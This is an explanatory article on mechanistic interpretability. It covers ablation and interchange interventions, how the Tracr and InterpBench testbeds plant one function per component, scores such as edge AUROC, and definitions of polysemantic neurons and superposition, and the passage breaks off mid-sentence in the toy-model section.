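# Polysemantic neurons and distributed features versus testbeds that give each component one function

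## Components, features and how a function is located in a model

Mechanistic interpretability studies the internal computations by which a neural network turns an input into an output. Engineers specify how a network learns but not what it learns, so after training nobody has a list of the steps it performs or where they happen. Localization is the attempt to identify which parts of a network carry out a given function. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists knowledge editing, steering and monitoring among the uses of understanding a network in this way.

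An ordinary trained network offers no known correct answer against which to test a localization method. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, know of no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct answer for a real-world model. Researchers therefore build small networks whose inner workings they fix in advance, usually with one function in one part, and check whether a method finds that part. It is unclear what success on such a network shows about a model that wasn't built that way. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) built a collection of these networks, described in *INTERPBENCH*, and warn that results on it may not carry over to larger models because each network performs only one algorithmic task. They also think that a method that fails on these networks will fail on large models, so the test would still be useful as a filter. The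 underlying doubt dates back at least to 1986, when, as Barez and colleagues recount, Hinton and colleagues were discussing how a network can represent one concept across many units.

### The parts of a transformer

The networks discussed here are transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. It starts as an encoding of the token. Each later part of the network reads the stream through a linear map and adds a vector to it, and the final sum determines the prediction. No processing happens in the stream itself. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

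Two kinds of parts do the reading and writing. Attention heads move information from one token position to another. If xⱼ is the stream at position j, a head's output at position i is

O Σⱼ aᵢⱼ V xⱼ

where the weights aᵢⱼ fix which positions the head draws on, and the matrices V and O fix what it copies and how it writes the result. Several heads work side by side in each layer, often in only 64 or 128 dimensions each. An MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron") works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function f to each entry of the result separately, and multiplies by a second matrix to write back. Those separate entries are the neurons, and a block typically has four times as many of them as the stream has dimensions. Heads, MLP blocks, neurons and whole layers are all components, parts that the architecture itself marks off.

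The activations of a block's neurons on one token form a point in an activation space with one axis per neuron. A direction in that space is any fixed weighted combination of neurons, and an axis is a direction that involves a single neuron. The nonlinearity makes the axes special. For example, ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone, so it maps the vector (1, −1) to (1, 0). Rotating the vector by 45 degrees before applying ReLU gives (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns (1, −1). The two results differ, so rotating the neuron axes changes the network.

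The residual stream has no built-in axes. Suppose one component writes to it through a matrix W and a later one reads from it through a matrix R, so that RW describes what passes between them. If we rotate every write by Q and undo the rotation in every read, the product becomes (RQᵀ)(QW), which equals RW. The stream's coordinates have changed, but the model behaves as before. Elhage and colleagues say that MLP activations, unlike the stream, have a "privileged basis", meaning that the architecture encourages features to line up with the axes. This encouragement is weak, though, and they report that they found it hard to form hypotheses about most neurons.

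Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, examined a trained model with 200 million parameters and found extreme values concentrated in particular coordinates of the residual stream, typically 20 to 60 out of 1,280 in a layer. They then rotated a version of the model whose normalization step is unaffected by rotation, and its error barely changed. When they trained a model with random rotations between the stream and the components, it performed just as well, and the stream no longer had extreme coordinates. They tentatively attributed these coordinates to Adam, a training algorithm that rescales the update for each parameter separately. A later LessWrong post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, explains why Adam is a plausible cause. If a network's parameters are rotated before training and rotated back afterward, plain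 gradient descent produces the same model as it would without the rotation, but Adam produces a different one. The extreme coordinates therefore seem to be a by-product of training that the model does not need.

### Functions, features and circuits

A function is a step of computation that a model performs, such as adding two numbers or checking whether a token is "x". A feature is, roughly, a property of the input that the model represents internally, and most researchers look for it as a direction in activation space. The word has no agreed definition. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, linear directions and the nodes of a circuit among the things called features, and attributes the variety to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025), a paper on learning theory, finds that definitions in interpretability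 generally lack a precise mathematical form. Learning theory has a precise definition, based on how a network's outputs respond to small changes in its weights, but the paper acknowledges that it is of limited help for interpretation.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) identifies the ambiguity that causes the most trouble for localization. "Feature" sometimes means a vehicle, the neuron or direction inside the model, and sometimes a content, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. If a feature is a neuron, it has exactly one component by definition. If it is a content, how many components carry it is an open empirical question. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines feature localization as identifying the components responsible for specific features, and gives one neuron per feature as the ideal. Here "feature" means a content, and the hope is that a single neuron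 carries it.

A circuit is the subset of components and connections that carries out a given behaviour. Tan and colleagues make this definition exact by representing the model as a graph whose nodes are heads and MLP blocks. Each component connects to every later one, because later components can read whatever it adds to the stream. A head has three inputs, two that set its attention weights and one for the content it copies, so an earlier component can reach it in three ways. A circuit is a sparse subgraph sufficient to reproduce the behaviour. The test models in their study have between 38 and 128 nodes and between 110 and 1,520 connections. A graph with single neurons as nodes can exceed billions of connections even for a fairly small language model, which is one practical reason so much work uses heads and blocks instead.

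### Ablation and interchange on a small example

Suppose a model adds three digits, each from 1 to 9, in two steps. Component A adds the first two digits, and component B adds the third digit to A's result. A third component, C, is idle. On the input (1, 2, 3), A's activation is 3 and the output is 6. Someone who sees only the inputs and outputs cannot tell this model from one in which A adds the last two digits and B adds the first digit to A's result.

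Ablation replaces a component's activation with another value to see what changes. Zero ablation sets A to 0, and the output drops to 3. Mean ablation sets A to its average over many inputs, here 10, and the output becomes 13. Resample ablation sets A to its value on another input. On (5, 2, 4) that value is 7, so the output becomes 7 + 3 = 10. None of these outputs is 6, the correct sum of 1, 2 and 3, so all three ablations show that the model uses A.

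An interchange intervention is a resample ablation whose result the experimenter compares with a hypothesis. Gupta and colleagues define it as the model's output on a base input when chosen activations take the values they would have on a source input. With (1, 2, 3) as base and (5, 2, 4) as source, the hypothesis "A adds the first two digits" predicts (5 + 2) + 3 = 10, while "A adds the last two" predicts 1 + (2 + 4) = 7. The model outputs 10, which rules out the second hypothesis. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the hypothesis and the model give the same output.

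A single swap is weak evidence of a node's effect, because the source input may give the node the same value it already had. With (2, 1, 9) as the source, for example, A's value is 3 again and the output stays at 6, as if A did nothing. This happens for about 7 per cent of random input pairs. Gupta and colleagues therefore test many pairs and define a node's effect as the share of pairs on which the swap makes the output wrong. That share is about 93 per cent for A and zero for C.

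The choice of replacement value also matters. Since the digits run from 1 to 9, A is never 0 in normal use, so zero ablation gives B a value it never otherwise receives. Zero ablation can also mislead in a subtler way when a component writes a constant. Suppose C always writes a 2, and B subtracts 2 to compensate. C has no part in adding the particular numbers, and mean and resample ablation don't change the output, because C's average and its value on any other input are also 2. Zero ablation removes the constant and makes every answer wrong by 2. Gupta and colleagues found something similar in models they had trained with interchange interventions. Only the components of the intended circuit had an effect under mean ablation, but others also did under zero ablation. They take this as a possible sign that the intended circuits are "not entirely true", while noting that researchers widely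 regard zero ablation as unreliable. Their training method allows components outside the circuit to contribute a constant, so the unreliability of zero ablation seems the more likely explanation, though the intended circuits may still not be entirely true.

### Scoring a located circuit

When nobody knows the true circuit, researchers usually test faithfulness instead. They ablate everything outside the proposed circuit and check whether the model still performs the task. In the adding model, the circuit made of A and B passes this test, but the whole model trivially passes too, so the score must also account for circuit size. Tan and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten sizes, from a thousandth of the connections to all of them, and take the area under the resulting curve. Gupta and colleagues point out that faithfulness is a weaker form of causal consistency, which also requires a circuit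 to predict how the output changes when someone intervenes inside the network.

A circuit can be faithful, meaning that it preserves the model's behaviour, without containing the connections the model really uses. The results of Tan and colleagues contain an example. Their method, Graph Circuit Learning, trains a second network to recognise circuit connections from known cases. They compared it with node-wise Subnetwork Probing, which searches for a small set of components that keeps the behaviour intact. Graph Circuit Learning scored higher on average precision, which rewards ranking true connections first (0.489 to 0.352), but slightly lower on the area under the faithfulness curve (0.820 to 0.861). Each method did better on the kind of score closest to its training objective.

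An answer key lets researchers compare a method's results directly with the true circuit. Most methods score each connection by how likely it is to belong to the circuit. Researchers usually summarize these scores with the edge AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, where an "edge" is a connection). This is the probability that a randomly chosen true connection scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The following invented scores are for five connections in the adding model, excluding those from the input.

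| Connection | In the answer key? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | yes | 0.9 |
| C to B | no | 0.7 |
| B to output | yes | 0.6 |
| A to output | no | 0.3 |
| C to output | no | 0.1 |

Two true and three false connections make six true-false pairs. "A to B" outscores all three false connections, and "B to output" outscores two of them but scores below "C to B". The true connection therefore scores higher in five of the six pairs, which gives an AUROC of about 0.83. Plotting the share of true connections accepted against the share of false ones as the acceptance threshold falls produces a curve with the same area under it, (1/3 × 1/2) + (2/3 × 1) = 5/6.

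Despite the score of 0.83, someone who took the top two connections as the circuit would get one right and one wrong. Similarly, in practice, Graph Circuit Learning reached a median edge AUROC of 0.946 on 16 test models. But when Tan and colleagues allowed it no more connections than the answer key contains, its median precision (the share of chosen connections that were true) was 0.534, and its median recall (the share of true connections that it chose) was 0.462. The key lists only 5.7 per cent of the connections in the median case, so a method can earn a high AUROC largely by ranking the many irrelevant connections low.

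Even the ranking of the methods depends on how the curve is drawn. With ten points per curve, EAP-IG, which estimates each connection's effect from gradients, had the best median. With all score thresholds, ACDC, which tests removing connections one at a time, came first at 0.979.

### Sharing and spreading

Even if a key names A as the place where the model adds the first two digits, A may also do other things, and other parts of the model may also add those digits.

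A component is shared when it serves several functions. Suppose that on other inputs A also checks whether a token is "x". A method that picks out A for the addition has found the right component, and every swap in the adding task has the predicted result. But deleting A to stop the model adding also removes the check, and tests limited to sums of digits would not reveal this side effect.

In spreading, several components carry one function. Suppose A and a twin each write half of the sum, and B adds the halves. Swapping A alone, with the same base and source as before, gives 3.5 + 1.5 + 3 = 8, which is between the undisturbed 6 and the predicted 10. Getting 10 requires swapping both twins. The problem is worse when the twins are redundant. If each writes the whole sum and B uses the larger value, zero ablation of either twin changes nothing, while ablating both lowers the output by 3. Tan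 and colleagues measure this kind of dependence between two connections as the effect of ablating both minus the sum of the two separate effects. For the redundant twins' outputs, this is −3 − (0 + 0) = −3, but a method that ablates one connection at a time would score both as irrelevant.

A network can also share components between features and spread features across several components at the same time, as it would under superposition, the popular hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. Gupta and colleagues say that the models in their 2024 evaluation, which perform one task each, have too few features to show superposition.

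## How testbeds give each component one function

To build a ground-truth testbed, researchers start with a program whose steps they know and produce a network that carries it out. They can write the network's weights directly from the program or train a network while forcing each step into a chosen component. InterpBench, a collection by Gupta and colleagues, mostly combines the two methods. A compiler turns a program into a network, and a second, more natural network then learns to copy the first.

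### Compiling a program into weights

The programs are written in RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), a small language that Weiss and colleagues introduced in 2021 to describe what transformers compute. A RASP variable holds one value per token position. An elementwise operation computes a new value at each position from the values already there, roughly as an MLP block does. A select-aggregate operation moves information between positions, as attention does. For each position, "select" marks which positions to read from, and "aggregate" averages a variable over them.

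Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, present a compiler that turns such programs into transformer weights. Their main example, frac_prevs, computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

With the comparison "<=", each position uses itself and every earlier position, so the fraction includes the current token. For the input "xacx", is_x is 1, 0, 0, 1 and the output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Tracr compiles the program in six steps.

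1. It traces the program and builds a graph of it. The tokens and their positions are the starting points, each operation is a node, and the output is the end point.
2. It works out which values each variable can take. The list is finite because the vocabulary and the input length are limited. Here is_x can be 0 or 1, and with at most three tokens frac_prevs can be 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1.
3. It translates each operation separately, using a library of hand-designed blocks. The elementwise operation is_x becomes an MLP block. The select-aggregate operation becomes an attention head, in which the selector fixes the attention weights and the aggregation fixes what the head copies.
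4. It assigns the blocks to layers. Attention and MLP layers alternate, starting with attention, but frac_prevs needs its MLP block before its head. The model therefore gets an idle attention layer at the start and an idle MLP layer at the end.
5. It constructs the residual stream by giving every variable its own subspace, orthogonal to all the others and reserved for that variable throughout the network. The stream for frac_prevs has 14 dimensions. Twelve encode the input, one holds is_x and one holds frac_prevs.
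6. It writes out the weight matrices. At this point it merges MLP blocks that can run in parallel into a single layer, and does the same with parallel heads.

In the finished model, the MLP block writes a 1 into the is_x dimension wherever the token is "x". The head at position i then gives a weight of almost exactly 1/i to each of the first i tokens and almost none to later ones. It writes

(1/i) Σⱼ≤ᵢ is_xⱼ

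into the frac_prevs dimension, which at the third token of "xacx" is (1 + 0 + 0)/3 = 1/3. Every component either has one function or does nothing.

Lindner and colleagues deliberately kept a one-to-one correspondence between selectors and attention heads. RASP lets a programmer join two selectors with "and" or "or", which a single attention head cannot do in general. A mechanical rewriting would get around this problem, but they left it out of the compiler because it would need many more dimensions and break the correspondence.

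Even so, functions and components don't match perfectly in compiled models. Suppose frac_prevs also had to check whether each token is "y". The two checks could run in parallel, so step 6 would put them in the same MLP layer, though in different neurons. Locating the "x" check in that layer would be correct, but it wouldn't distinguish the "x" check from the "y" check.

Tracr can also split one operation between two components. RASP has an operation that counts how many positions a selector selects, and Tracr's sorting program uses it to find where each number belongs. Tracr builds this operation from an attention head and an MLP block. If the selector selects w positions, the head divides its attention equally among them and a start-of-sequence token, so that token gets a weight of 1/(w + 1). The head does all the comparing, and the MLP block then converts this weight into the count, w.

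### Training a network to follow a program

Compiled models are very different from trained ones. Gupta and colleagues point out that most of their weights and activations are zero, and that none of their features are in superposition. The program's variables also line up with the axes of the residual stream, so a researcher can read them off directly. Lindner and colleagues warn that an interpretability tool could exploit this alignment and do well for the wrong reason. They tried compressing the stream to make the models more realistic, but a compressed model may no longer follow the original program.

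Gupta and colleagues instead trained new networks, starting from a method that Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2022 called interchange intervention training (IIT). It uses a high-level model H, which may be a compiled program, and a network N that is to learn the same computation. The builder first assigns each variable V of H to a set of components Π(V) in N. Training then performs the same interchange intervention on both models and penalizes any difference between their outputs. If swap(M, b, s, V) stands for the output of model M after an interchange intervention on V, with base b and source s, the interchange loss is

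Loss(swap(H, b, s, V), swap(N, b, s, Π(V)))

added up over pairs of inputs. For categorical outputs the loss function is cross-entropy, and for numerical ones it is the squared error.

The adding model from the previous section shows why this pushes a function into one component. When A and a twin each carried half of the first sum, swapping A alone gave 8 instead of 10. If the builder has assigned the sum to A, that gap adds to the loss, and training can close it by moving the whole sum into A.

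But the interchange loss doesn't test components that the builder left unassigned. Gupta and colleagues give the example of a program that computes 3x + 2 and a network with three nodes, only one of which belongs to the circuit. The network can have perfect accuracy and pass every interchange test while the other two nodes still affect the output. Suppose node A, the one in the circuit, writes 3x + 2, node B writes x, node C writes −x, and the network adds them up. On x = 1 the output is 5, which is correct. If A takes its value from x = 4, the output is 14, which matches the program's output for x = 4. But if only B takes its value from x = 4, the output changes from 5 to 8, even though B isn't in the circuit.

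To correct this, Gupta and colleagues developed strict interchange intervention training (SIIT), which adds a strictness loss. Let U be an unassigned component and y_b the correct output for the base input. The strictness loss is

Loss(y_b, swap(N, b, s, U))

so swapping U should leave the answer correct. In the example it penalizes the 8 that results from swapping B. A third term, the behaviour loss

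Loss(y_b, N(b))

penalizes wrong answers when nobody intervenes. For the 16 models in their evaluation, Gupta and colleagues gave the interchange and behaviour losses a weight of 1 and the strictness loss a weight between 0.4 and 10, depending on the task. They continued training until the network passed every interchange test and every strictness test on the validation data.

The strictness loss worked as intended for single components. With IIT alone, several components outside the circuit had large effects on the output, but with SIIT, swapping an outside component usually changed no outputs, and never more than 9 per cent of them in any of the 16 models.

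This guarantee has two limits. Unassigned components become idle on inputs drawn from the task, but they could do anything on other inputs. The original procedure also swaps only one unassigned component at a time, so others can become active and compensate for it. When Gupta and colleagues trained 69 further models, they instead selected each unassigned component with a probability of one half and swapped all the selected ones together. They also combined the three losses into a single sum, whereas the original procedure updated the network separately for each loss.

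### The InterpBench models

InterpBench contains 86 models. Gupta and colleagues produced the programs for 26 of them by prompting GPT-4 and took the programs for another 59 from TracrBench, a collection of RASP programs by Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024). The remaining model comes from a hand-written circuit. The tasks are simple, such as reversing a sequence, removing repeated tokens, flagging spam by keyword or squaring each number.

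For the program-based models, Gupta and colleagues matched each compiled layer to the same layer of the new network. Within that layer, they assigned each compiled head to a randomly chosen head and each compiled MLP block to the whole MLP block. The new networks have up to four heads per layer and the compiled ones usually have one or two, so some heads in the new networks are outside the circuit.

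The hand-written circuit is for indirect object identification (IOI). In this task, a model reads a sentence such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a book to" and must supply the name that occurs only once. Gupta and colleagues simplified a circuit that other researchers had proposed for the language model GPT-2. One head finds the repeated name, another passes on which name to avoid, and a third raises the probability of all the other names. Gupta and colleagues trained a network with six layers of four heads each, and assigned each step to an entire layer.

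Two tests of realism compared compiled and SIIT models with "natural" ones, networks that had learned the same tasks by ordinary training. The first ran the localization method ACDC on each kind of model, mean-ablated everything ACDC had rejected, and recorded the accuracy at different thresholds. Over five tasks, the average correlation with the natural models' accuracy was 0.80 for the SIIT models and 0.57 for the compiled ones. The second test compared the distribution of weights on frac_prevs. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two distributions differ, was 0.16 between the natural and SIIT models and 6.87 between the natural and compiled ones.

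These results support the claim that SIIT models resemble trained networks more than compiled ones do. Networks trained without the strictness loss came slightly closer (0.86 and 0.12), but Gupta and colleagues consider the difference too small to interpret. More importantly for localization, the natural models had also learned only one small task each, so the comparison cannot show whether the planted functions are arranged as they would be in a network that performs many tasks.

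### How localization methods scored

Gupta and colleagues tested five methods on the 16 models. ACDC works backwards from the output and tests each connection by replacing the value that passes through it. Subnetwork Probing uses gradient descent to find a small set of components, and a second version finds a small set of connections instead. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effects of all replacements at once by multiplying the change in each activation by the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation. EAP-IG (EAP with integrated gradients) averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs.

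The main measure was edge AUROC. The table compares ACDC with each of the other methods. The last column gives the Vargha–Delaney effect size, which is the probability that a randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen score from the other method, with ties counting as half.

| ACDC compared with | p-value | Probability that ACDC scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Subnetwork Probing on components | 0.0004 | 0.742 |
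| Subnetwork Probing on connections | 0.028 | 0.541 |
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.910 |
| EAP-IG | 0.099 | 0.555 |

Earlier tests, mostly on circuits researchers had found by hand, had not shown a clear difference between ACDC and Subnetwork Probing. InterpBench did show one between ACDC and the component version of Subnetwork Probing. ACDC's advantage over the connection version is statistically significant but tiny, below the 0.56 at which Gupta and colleagues begin to call an effect small. They also conclude from the last row that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on these tasks. With only 16 models, finding no difference is weak evidence that none exists.

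EAP may have scored poorly because of how the models were trained. Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients in SIIT models were very small, possibly because they had trained the models until they passed every test. When a network's output has such high confidence, a slight change to an activation barely affects it, even if a full swap would make the answer wrong. EAP measures only the effect of a slight change, whereas ACDC makes the full swap and EAP-IG can detect a change in the output somewhere between the two inputs. The low score could therefore reflect the training as much as how well EAP finds circuits.

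Tan and colleagues later reran the methods on a different set of 16 models, 15 of them from InterpBench, and got a different ranking. With all score thresholds, EAP had a median edge AUROC of 0.960, compared with 0.855 for Subnetwork Probing on connections and 0.848 for Subnetwork Probing on components. In the original evaluation, Subnetwork Probing on components had an 84 per cent chance of outscoring EAP. The models and the scoring details both differ, so it's hard to say which change matters. But a ranking this sensitive to the choice of models and scoring is a poor guide to which method would work best on a large language model.

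### Signs that the circuits are not exact

The builders trained the models to pass interchange interventions, so other kinds of ablation provide a more independent check. In some models, zero ablation disagrees widely with the answer key. The disagreement is worst in a model that computes the fraction of opening brackets minus the fraction of closing ones. Zeroing a component outside its circuit changed 75 per cent of outputs in the median case and all of them in the most extreme case. Zeroing a component inside the circuit changed between 82 and 98 per cent, so zero ablation barely distinguished the two groups. In the frac_prevs model, zeroing one component outside the circuit changed 43 per cent of outputs.

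The strictness loss permits constant contributions, which could account for much of this. Gupta and colleagues found that most of the outside components with a large effect under zero ablation had small activations that varied little. They could not explain all of these components. For example, they don't understand the role of one MLP block in a word-counting model.

Several circuits in the answer keys fail the usual test of faithfulness, and this second result is harder to attribute to constants. When Gupta and colleagues mean-ablated all the components outside the circuit at once, the frac_prevs model's accuracy fell to zero and the bracket model's to 52.5 per cent. On the classification tasks, accuracy ranged from 63 to 100 per cent.

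Gupta and colleagues point out that numerical tasks have a strict criterion, counting an output as wrong if it is off by 0.05, and that replacing many activations together can put a network in a state it never normally reaches. Loosening the tolerance to 0.25 raises the frac_prevs model's accuracy to 84 per cent, but the quantity it computes lies between 0 and 1, so an error of 0.25 is large. If every unassigned component wrote a constant, replacing each output with its average should change nothing. It seems more likely that some of these components carry small amounts of information about the input, or compensate for one another, in ways that tests on one component at a time miss. The later training procedure, which swaps several unassigned components together, should reduce this problem.

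An answer key can also include a component that does nothing. In the model that copies its input unchanged, the reported effects of the circuit's components range from 0 to 1, with quartiles of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. These figures fit a circuit of two components, where swapping one changes every answer and swapping the other changes none. A localization method that left out the second component would lose points, even though leaving it out is reasonable.

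### What an answer key takes for granted

An InterpBench answer key records which connections belong to the circuit. Each component's function comes from the program and the assignment. Scoring a method against the key involves assumptions about whether one component can serve several functions, whether one function can be spread across several components, and where one component ends and another begins.

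Tasks cannot share components in these models, because each model has only one task and, as Gupta and colleagues admit, "too few features to show superposition". For the same reason, they did not use the models to evaluate sparse autoencoders, a popular way of looking for features. Operations within a task can still share a component, for example where the compiler has merged two parallel operations into one MLP layer. The key then marks the whole layer as part of the circuit, so a method that separates the two operations gets no more credit than one that doesn't.

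Training discourages the network from spreading a function across components. The interchange loss penalizes a network in which a function needs more components than the builder assigned to it, and the strictness loss penalizes contributions from other components. If an ordinary network would have divided the function among five heads, the testbed contains a version in which one head performs all of it. A method that can find only functions concentrated in this way can still score well.

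However, both losses operate on whole components, so they don't limit how a function is spread within one. Suppose an MLP block must write a 1 when the token is "x". One neuron could do this alone, or four neurons could each write a quarter. Swapping the block replaces the activations of all its neurons at once, so the result is the same in both cases. All three losses are zero for either network, and both networks have the same key, which lists the block as part of the circuit. Some of the block's neurons could be polysemantic without changing the key.

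The same is true of the parts of a head. Training doesn't determine whether a head does its work through the inputs that set its attention weights or through the content it copies. During scoring, Gupta and colleagues count the whole head as found if a method selects any of its three inputs. How finely a testbed fixes the location of a function depends on how its builders made it:

| Models | Smallest unit with a known function | What remains unknown |
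|---|---|---|
| Tracr | A head, the neurons for one operation, or a subspace of the stream | Nothing, since the compiler writes every weight |
| InterpBench, from programs | A whole head or a whole MLP block | The neurons, the inputs within a head and the directions in the stream |
| InterpBench, IOI | A whole layer | Which heads in the layer do the work, and whether its MLP block does |

A good score on InterpBench is evidence that a method can find the head or block that performs a function, if the function has such a component, but not that it can find the right neuron. Gupta and colleagues suggest training models that assign functions to subspaces, which are finer-grained than heads or blocks, and giving each model several circuits. Later work on testbeds with several tasks per model followed the second suggestion.

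### Learning from the answer keys

Researchers still rely on this design, and Graph Circuit Learning (Tan et al., 2026) is even trained on the keys. It treats each connection as a point in a graph and links two points when one connection leads into the other. Each point carries six vectors, including the activation at the connection's source on two inputs and the gradient at its target. A neural network passes information between linked points and scores each connection. Training compares these scores with the key and gives extra weight to true connections when they are outnumbered by false ones.

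Graph Circuit Learning had a median edge AUROC of 0.946 on 16 models that were not in its training data, with the middle half of scores between 0.841 and 0.980. When Tan and colleagues removed the links, so that the network had to score each connection separately, the median fell to 0.926. They also adapted PGExplainer, an existing tool for explaining graph networks, which learns a mask for each model without using that model's key. PGExplainer reached 0.950 with ten points per curve. With all score thresholds, it reached only 0.887, compared with 0.945 for Graph Circuit Learning. It is therefore unclear how much Graph Circuit Learning gains from training on the keys.

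The attempt to collect enough training data also showed that the keys vary little. Tan and colleagues took 84 program-based models from InterpBench and discarded 48 because their circuits were identical to those of 8 others. This is probably because so many of the tasks apply one arithmetic function to each token. Programs for doubling, squaring and taking the sine can each compile to a single MLP block in the same place, and so to the same key. The 25 models left for training fall into only seven groups of related programs and circuits.

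Tan and colleagues selected 30 more programs from TracrBench and applied SIIT to them, but kept only eight. They excluded 21 because the trained network failed to reproduce the program's behaviour on new inputs, and one because it took too long to compile. Training a network to follow a given program evidently doesn't always work, even for small programs, and a testbed includes only the models for which it worked.

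Training on the keys makes their assumptions matter more. When researchers use a key only for scoring, an unrealistic assumption can make a method look better or worse than it is. Graph Circuit Learning trains on the keys, so it can also learn the assumption. In all its training examples, the builders confined each planted function to components they chose, and no component serves a second task. The method could therefore misjudge a head that serves several tasks in an ordinary model. Tan and colleagues have not tested it on ordinary models, and they limit their conclusions to semi-synthetic ones.

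## Polysemanticity, superposition and distributed features defined

A testbed whose answer key assigns each function its own component represents a trained network well only if training also keeps functions apart. Interpretability researchers use the terms "polysemantic", "distributed" and "superposition" for ways in which training may fail to do this. People often confuse the terms because one trained layer can have all three properties, but the properties have different consequences for localization. If a network has only rotated its features away from the neurons, another set of axes will separate them, whereas a network with more features than dimensions has too few axes to give each feature its own.

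### What the terms mean

A single neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several things that seem unrelated, such as French text and mentions of rain. Barez and colleagues add a causal condition: the neuron must be strongly active on inputs that contain either concept, and changing its activation must alter the behaviour connected with each. This is a higher standard than looking at the inputs that activate a neuron most. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 finding by Bolukbasi and colleagues that such inputs share a recognisable pattern about as often for random directions as for trained neurons.

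A feature is distributed if its direction has weight on many units. For example, if a layer of four neurons represents "the token is x" along the direction (½, ½, ½, ½), each neuron carries part of the feature. These neurons aren't necessarily polysemantic, because they might carry nothing else.

A layer is in superposition if it represents more features than it has dimensions. A space with m dimensions has at most m mutually orthogonal directions, so some of the features' directions must overlap, and reading one feature then picks up interference from others. Superposition is one possible explanation for the polysemanticity that researchers observe.

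Shi and colleagues use a more exact definition from Prieto and colleagues (2026). Every feature's direction must have a nonzero inner product with that of at least one other feature, and a single decoder must be able to recover every feature's value from the activations to a chosen tolerance. They measure recovery by

R² = 1 − E[(xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²] / Var[xᵢ]

where xᵢ is the feature's true value and x̂ᵢ is the decoder's estimate. The second requirement excludes a layer that has simply lost information. If a neuron turns on equally for dogs and for cars, and nothing else in the layer distinguishes them, the neuron is polysemantic but the layer doesn't hold "dog" and "car" in superposition. Directions can also overlap when there are fewer features than dimensions, so Shi and colleagues count the recoverable features per dimension separately. Here "superposition" means that this count is above one.

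When two feature directions in a layer of neurons overlap, at least one neuron is polysemantic. The inner product of directions u and v is u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + …, with one term per neuron, so if it isn't zero, at least one neuron has weight from both features. Neurons can also be polysemantic without overlap, because the terms can cancel. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) both use both neurons, but their inner product is 1 − 1 = 0. The following examples use two neurons, whose activations may be negative.

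| Feature directions | Polysemantic neuron? | Distributed feature? | Superposition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | no | no | no |
| (0.7, 0.7) alone | no | yes | no |
| (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7) | yes | yes | no |
| (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1) | yes | no | yes |
| (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87) | yes | yes | yes |

Superposition can occur without polysemantic neurons only where there are no neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of word embeddings, which have no special axes, and the residual stream is similar.

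Neuroscientists use a related term, mixed selectivity, for neurons that respond to combinations of task variables. Suppose two yes/no variables, a and b, describe a trial. If two neurons encode a and b separately, a linear readout of their activity can't compute "exactly one of them is true". Adding a third neuron that is active only when both are true makes this possible, since the answer is a + b − 2ab. The mixed neuron raises the number of dimensions that the population's activity spans. Shi and colleagues report that Rigotti and colleagues (2013) found this effect in prefrontal neurons, and that Orhan and Ma (2015) showed that mixing can make the original variables harder to recover. Superposition instead packs extra features into a fixed number of dimensions, and the network must still be able to recover them.

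### The toy model of superposition

The simplest case of superposition has two features and one dimension. Suppose the features x₁ and x₂ are each 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, independently of each other. A network could keep x₁ and drop x₂, which gives an expected squared error of p. Or it could store both in opposite directions, as h = x₁ − x₂, and read them back as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If only x₂ is active, h is −1 and the readings are 0 and 1, which is correct. The readings are wrong only when both features are active, because then h is 0 and both readings are 0. This happens with probability p² and gives a squared error of 2, so the expected squared error is 2p². At p = 0.05, the expected squared error is 0.005 if the network stores both features and 0.05 if it drops one.

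For this case, Shi and colleagues show that sharing has the lower error whenever p is below one half, assuming that the network reads a dropped feature as zero. This advantage depends on the ReLU, which gives an R² of 1 − p/(1 − p), or about 0.95 at p = 0.05. The best linear readout reaches only 0.5, however rare the features are. A linear probe, which is a linear readout trained to detect a feature, could therefore score badly on a feature that the layer represents almost perfectly.

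Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on a general version of this problem. The input x has n features, each of which is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. An m × n matrix W compresses the input to h = Wx, and the network then tries to reconstruct it as

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column Wᵢ is the direction of feature i, and the entry of WᵀW in row i and column j gives how much feature j leaks into the reading of feature i. The bias b shifts each reading up or down. Training minimizes Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

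In one experiment, networks had only two dimensions in which to represent five features of differing importance. With dense inputs, they represented the two most important features in orthogonal directions and left out the other three. With sparser inputs, they began to represent the others too. When all five features were equally important and each was active 5 per cent of the time, their directions formed a regular pentagon.

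Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart and have an inner product of 0.31. The others are 144 degrees apart, with an inner product of −0.81. If only feature 1 is active, with value 1, the readings before the ReLU are

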